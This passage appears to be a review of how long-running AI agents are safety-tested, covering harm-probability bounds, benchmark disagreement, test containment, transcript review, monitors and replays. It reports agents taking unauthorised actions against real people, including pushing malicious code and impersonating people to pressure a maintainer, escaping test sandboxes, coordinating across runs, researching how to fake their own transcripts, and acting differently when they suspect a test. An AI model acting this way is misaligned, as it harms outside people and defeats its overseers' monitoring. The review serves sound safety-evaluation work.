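This is correct on average, but any single estimate can be off. The ratio p/q is also a product over all the tokens in a reply, so it could become very unstable for long outputs if the two models differ throughout. The researchers limit this partly by steering only the first part of the reply. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk for others.

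Three other methods offer some kind of guarantee. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict how many replies to a prompt it will take to get an unsafe one. The method trains a predictor, tests it on prompts it hasn't seen, and adjusts its predictions until the first unsafe reply comes no earlier than predicted for about 90% of prompts. Successive replies don't have to be independent, so the method is suitable in principle for adaptive attacks.

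The 90% figure applies to new prompts as a whole, provided they come from the same source as the test prompts, but not to a selected group, such as the prompts with the highest predicted safety. The method also still requires long tests, because predicting 1,000 safe replies requires some calibration prompts that the researchers are prepared to sample 1,000 times.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) extend their BOA search program from single replies to agents in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*. The program builds a tree of what the agent could write and what its tools would return, and explores risky branches first. The safety score is the share of probability on safe trajectories, counting only trajectories above a chosen likelihood threshold. They ran the search on prompts where four open models had all behaved safely in the standard test, which always uses the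 most likely next token. The search still found unsafe behaviour, and the best model's average score was 0.88.

If the search covers every trajectory above the threshold and finds no harm, it proves that the judge considers none of them harmful. A search limited to ten minutes per prompt will rarely cover them all. The scores are also hard to interpret. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues describe them as the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labelled safe. Because the search favours risky branches, this fraction could make an agent look more dangerous than it is. Leaving out trajectories below the threshold could make it look safer than it is, since each may be unlikely but there may be many of them.

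*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a minimum probability of harm. Its program also searches the tree of possible replies. Whenever the program finds a harmful opening, it adds that opening's probability to a running total, assuming that a reply stays harmful once it becomes harmful. Under that assumption, the true probability of harm can't be lower than the total, however little of the tree the program has searched.

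This can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. For an upper limit, Nazeri and colleagues use ordinary random samples and a standard confidence interval. In one experiment on a small Llama model, they bounded the probability of harm between about 0.00006% and 4.9%. The judge counted any output containing one of three forbidden terms as harmful, so a refusal that mentioned one would also have counted.

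| Method | What it establishes | Cost in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | An estimate of how often one prompt leads to harm | 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling |
| Calibrated bounds (Davidov and colleagues) | A minimum number of replies before the first unsafe one, correct for about 90% of new prompts | About 30 million replies from a 1-billion-parameter model |
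| Search (Lin and colleagues) | Examples of unsafe runs, and proof that none exist above the threshold if the search finishes | An average of 2 to 6 minutes per prompt on H100 chips |
| Sound lower bounds (Nazeri and colleagues) | A minimum probability of harm for one prompt | About an hour per experiment on one H100, with replies of up to 128 tokens |

None of these studies tested runs that last for hours. Thirty million day-long runs of a leading agent would not be affordable, unlike thirty million short replies from a small model.

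### Do safety benchmarks agree?

In their May 2026 analysis, Li and colleagues also tested 12 models on AgentHarm and three other agent benchmarks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench measures whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. The table shows the rate of unsafe behaviour for four of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
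|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured overall agreement between the benchmarks with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. They got 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no sign of agreement.

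Some disagreement is expected, because a model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at ignoring planted instructions. InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing to the ranking, since ten of the 11 models in the calculation scored 0%. The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is more worrying, because both are meant to measure prompt injection, yet three leading models failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues consider the 100% rates genuine because the models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workspaces. But a scoring mistake would probably affect every workspace similarly, so these figures need an independent check.

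None of the 40 benchmarks systematically measured how safety changes over extended use, and none tested whether safety rules survive compaction. The search for benchmarks didn't cover tests released after March 2026. Li and colleagues recommend that future tests follow each agent for at least ten sessions.

### What every report should state

- What counted as a failure, how the judge decided, and how often the judge was wrong on short and long runs
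- The model version, sampling settings, tools, permissions and method of compaction
- The length of the runs in steps, tokens and hours, the number of opportunities for harm, and why each run ended
- Failure rates at the first step, at the last step and at any step, with recovery and severity
- A survival curve, with the number of runs still under observation at each point
- The number of tries and tokens per goal, and the results at several budgets
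- The rate of safe completion, and the rate of refusal on harmless counterparts
- Confidence intervals that treat repeated runs of one task as related
- The longest run tested, and the assumed hazard behind any claim about longer ones

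## How are long runs tested in practice, and what do the tests miss?

A tester can record all of this fairly easily for a 20-step run. Recording it for a run that lasts days is much harder, because the run is expensive to repeat and produces more text than anyone can read. The agent may also do real damage before the test is over.

### Choosing the tasks

A test should resemble the agent's real work in length as well as content. OpenAI's long-running internal model misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had missed, so OpenAI built new evaluations from those incidents. An incident proves that a failure is possible, and testers can use its record to get a realistic task and see how long the run had lasted before the failure.

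OpenAI reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use, but it gives no figures. Incidents are also a narrow sample, because they include only failures that someone noticed. If a developer trains the model on similar situations, a good score may mean only that the model has learned those situations. Keeping some incidents out of training would help to check for this.

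Length also limits how many times testers can repeat an evaluation, as *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) points out. If ten runs all go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Some runs need people as well as computing power. In the paper's example run, a human operator sent the agent 57 messages, many of them about permissions. At that rate, 300 runs would take about 17,000 messages.

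Testers can also start in the middle of a run, which lets them test late behaviour without running the early part. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave models a cybersecurity task and a summary of earlier failed attempts, as if compaction had just taken place. But the tester decides what the summary contains, and a model working from the beginning might never have reached that situation.

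### Keeping the agent inside the test

Both papers come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that had a serious incident during its own testing. In July 2026, it ran 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. Each agent had to solve a problem in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

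According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases people's caution prevented it, not a technical barrier.

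The behaviour began on July 25. UK AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, so some actions could have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

Several features of the test probably contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because UK AISI had thought this unnecessary for models with safety training. But the faulty instructions don't explain all of the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

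The incident is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but ordinary users don't get these models with the filters switched off. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

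This happened on a much larger scale in tests at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but found a way to communicate through a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the 1,200 runs were clearly not independent.

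Other tests reached real systems by accident. Irregular, which builds security evaluations, chose a fictional company name that happened to match a real web address. Most agents stayed inside the simulation, but a few tried to get into the real site, as Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

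*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 5 there had been at least four disclosures in a month of agents escaping their tests. In October, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff during an outside alignment evaluation. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events, all involving the company Trajectory Labs, and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Ordinary benchmarks can cause similar problems. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a volunteer's account of agents trying to get around website restrictions during public benchmark runs, although there is no evidence that they succeeded.

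UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. It then restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs its evaluations (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It had resumed most testing by October 1. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would assess outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run.

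Containment can make a test less realistic. Testers can't see how an agent would use the internet if it has no access, and an agent given imitation websites may notice that they are fake.

### Reading a run of 13 million tokens

After a long run, testers have to work out what happened. Pilditch and colleagues developed Transect, a program that turns the record of a long run into a timeline. They demonstrated it on a run of almost 13 million tokens, about the length of a hundred novels, in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write a paper about it. The run tested ability rather than safety, but a safety tester would also have to make sense of a very long record.

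Transect first numbers the main agent's outputs, 580 in this run. Ordinary code then extracts facts from the record, such as when compaction happened and how many tokens each part used. Next, a model judge labels each output with an activity from a fixed list, such as "debugging" or "writing up". The timeline shows all of this, and each label links to the text it is based on so a reviewer can check it.

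The timeline showed that about three quarters of the tokens went into writing and reviewing the paper. The judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, but Pilditch and colleagues note that the judge could also have missed some, because it gives each output only one main label. The same problem could hide a safety failure. If an agent copied customer data while fixing a program, the judge might label the whole step "debugging".

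Much of the run was also not visible to the judge. The main agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and they produced 89% of the tokens, but the activity labels cover only the main agent's outputs. Transect labels a sub-agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what it actually did. A separate part of the analysis traced 922 cases in which one agent session read a file that another had written, and the purpose remained unclear in 558 of them.

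All of this depends on an accurate record. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. They also developed working techniques for faking records of tool calls. Testers therefore need a separate record that the agent can't change.

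### How reliable are model judges on long runs?

To see how consistent the labels were, Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label every output five times. All five labels matched for 474 of the 580 outputs (81.7%). The model also classified why agents had read each other's files, and it gave the same answer all five times in 77.6% of the 214 cases it labelled.

Pilditch and colleagues stress that a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge could label an unauthorised deletion as routine tidying every time. Their judge was the same model as the agent, so the two may have shared blind spots. Several different models acting as judges could expose some of these mistakes, but measuring accuracy would require labels from human experts, which the study did not collect.

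The judge was also given at most three outputs before and three after the one it was labelling. That may be enough to recognise debugging, but not to detect that an agent is sharing a folder where it had saved private data 200 steps earlier. A judge given more of the run might detect this, though models often fail to connect pieces of a harmful request scattered through a long input.

The better evidence on judges' accuracy comes from short runs. In LPS-Bench, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 202 of 210 runs. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other on only 80% of runs with a few turns each, and they probably wouldn't agree more often on runs of several million tokens.

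However accurate a judge is, it can only label the transcripts it is given. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had reached real systems, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but with only four known incidents, a search that misses half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding them all. The first stage could also miss harm that left no sign of internet access.

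### Replaying a failure

A transcript shows what an agent did, but often not why. In a replay, testers put the model back into the situation where an earlier run went wrong, change something, and see whether the model behaves differently.

OpenAI used replays to test its new safeguards, including a monitor that follows the whole run. It notes in a footnote that the model does not always misbehave in the same way again, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI can't perfectly reconstruct the original environment. A replay in which the model behaves well doesn't show whether the monitor would catch misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves in 6 of 20 replays and the monitor catches all six, the monitor could still be missing up to 39% of such cases.

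OpenAI also judged the severity of the missed cases itself. In one case it rated low-severity, the model looked through other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. A tester who considered what could have happened might have rated this case as more severe.

Järviniemi and colleagues used replays to find out what would have stopped Mythos 5 in the July incident. They returned to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code and replaced the history with a summary. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to it that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

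After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it separately, saying that an attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still a high failure rate for such a direct instruction, and with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

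Short tests can miss the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions. A tester who only asked whether the attack was acceptable would have concluded that the model understood the limits. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, by their own answers, an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

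Mythos 5 also tended to find bad reasons for believing that its target was part of the test. For example, it often concluded that the software project's maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools. A human programmer who uses such tools would have the same file. The clearly invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that let the model continue, which Järviniemi and colleagues consider evidence of motivated reasoning. This resembles a self-jailbreak, except that the model argues about whether its victim is real instead of whether a request is harmless.

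Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about real-world harm, so a monitor that looked for such reasoning would have missed the rest. If a model discusses the risk but explains it away, a monitor may accept the explanation.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. If it thinks the environment is simulated, it may do things it would otherwise avoid, so the test exaggerates the danger. If it thinks the test is checking whether it behaves well, it may be more careful than usual, so the test makes it look safer than it is.

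Both problems affected a larger test by Järviniemi and colleagues. They put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
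|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

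GPT-5.5's 0% attack rate is less reassuring if practical obstacles stopped it from attacking. It might then attack more often where an attack is easier, or a more capable version might overcome those obstacles.

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do on the real internet, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models.

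Opus 5.5 and the other newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had lower attack rates because they are safer or because they are better at recognising this kind of test.

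Testers can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model described the environment as simulated. In July, Mythos 5 described a real person that way. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a safety problem, even when the environment really is simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is weaker evidence of safety, and testers would have to compare it with behaviour in monitored real use. OpenAI takes this approach, starting with limited, monitored access that it can pause if problems appear.

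### What a developer's own account can establish

A developer's report of its own failures is good evidence that they happened, since a company has little reason to invent embarrassing incidents. But the report is much weaker evidence that there were no others. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth incident only while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

Outside investigators can check some of this, but they depend on the developer for access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had put together the data and then to provide a more complete set of transcripts. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's plans to fix the problems.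 METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits, so a smaller organisation might struggle to repeat the work.

UK AISI was investigating its own mistakes in the July incident, so it too had an interest in the result. It shared transcripts with Anthropic, which published a separate analysis, and with METR for an independent review. Even with full access to the models' reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues had only indirect evidence for their suspicion that training had put too much weight on completing tasks. Testing this would require training details they didn't have.

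Official guidance on testing is developing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices the institute considers most urgent for developers. UK AISI says it isn't trying to impose requirements, so under these proposals developers would still decide how much outsiders get to see.
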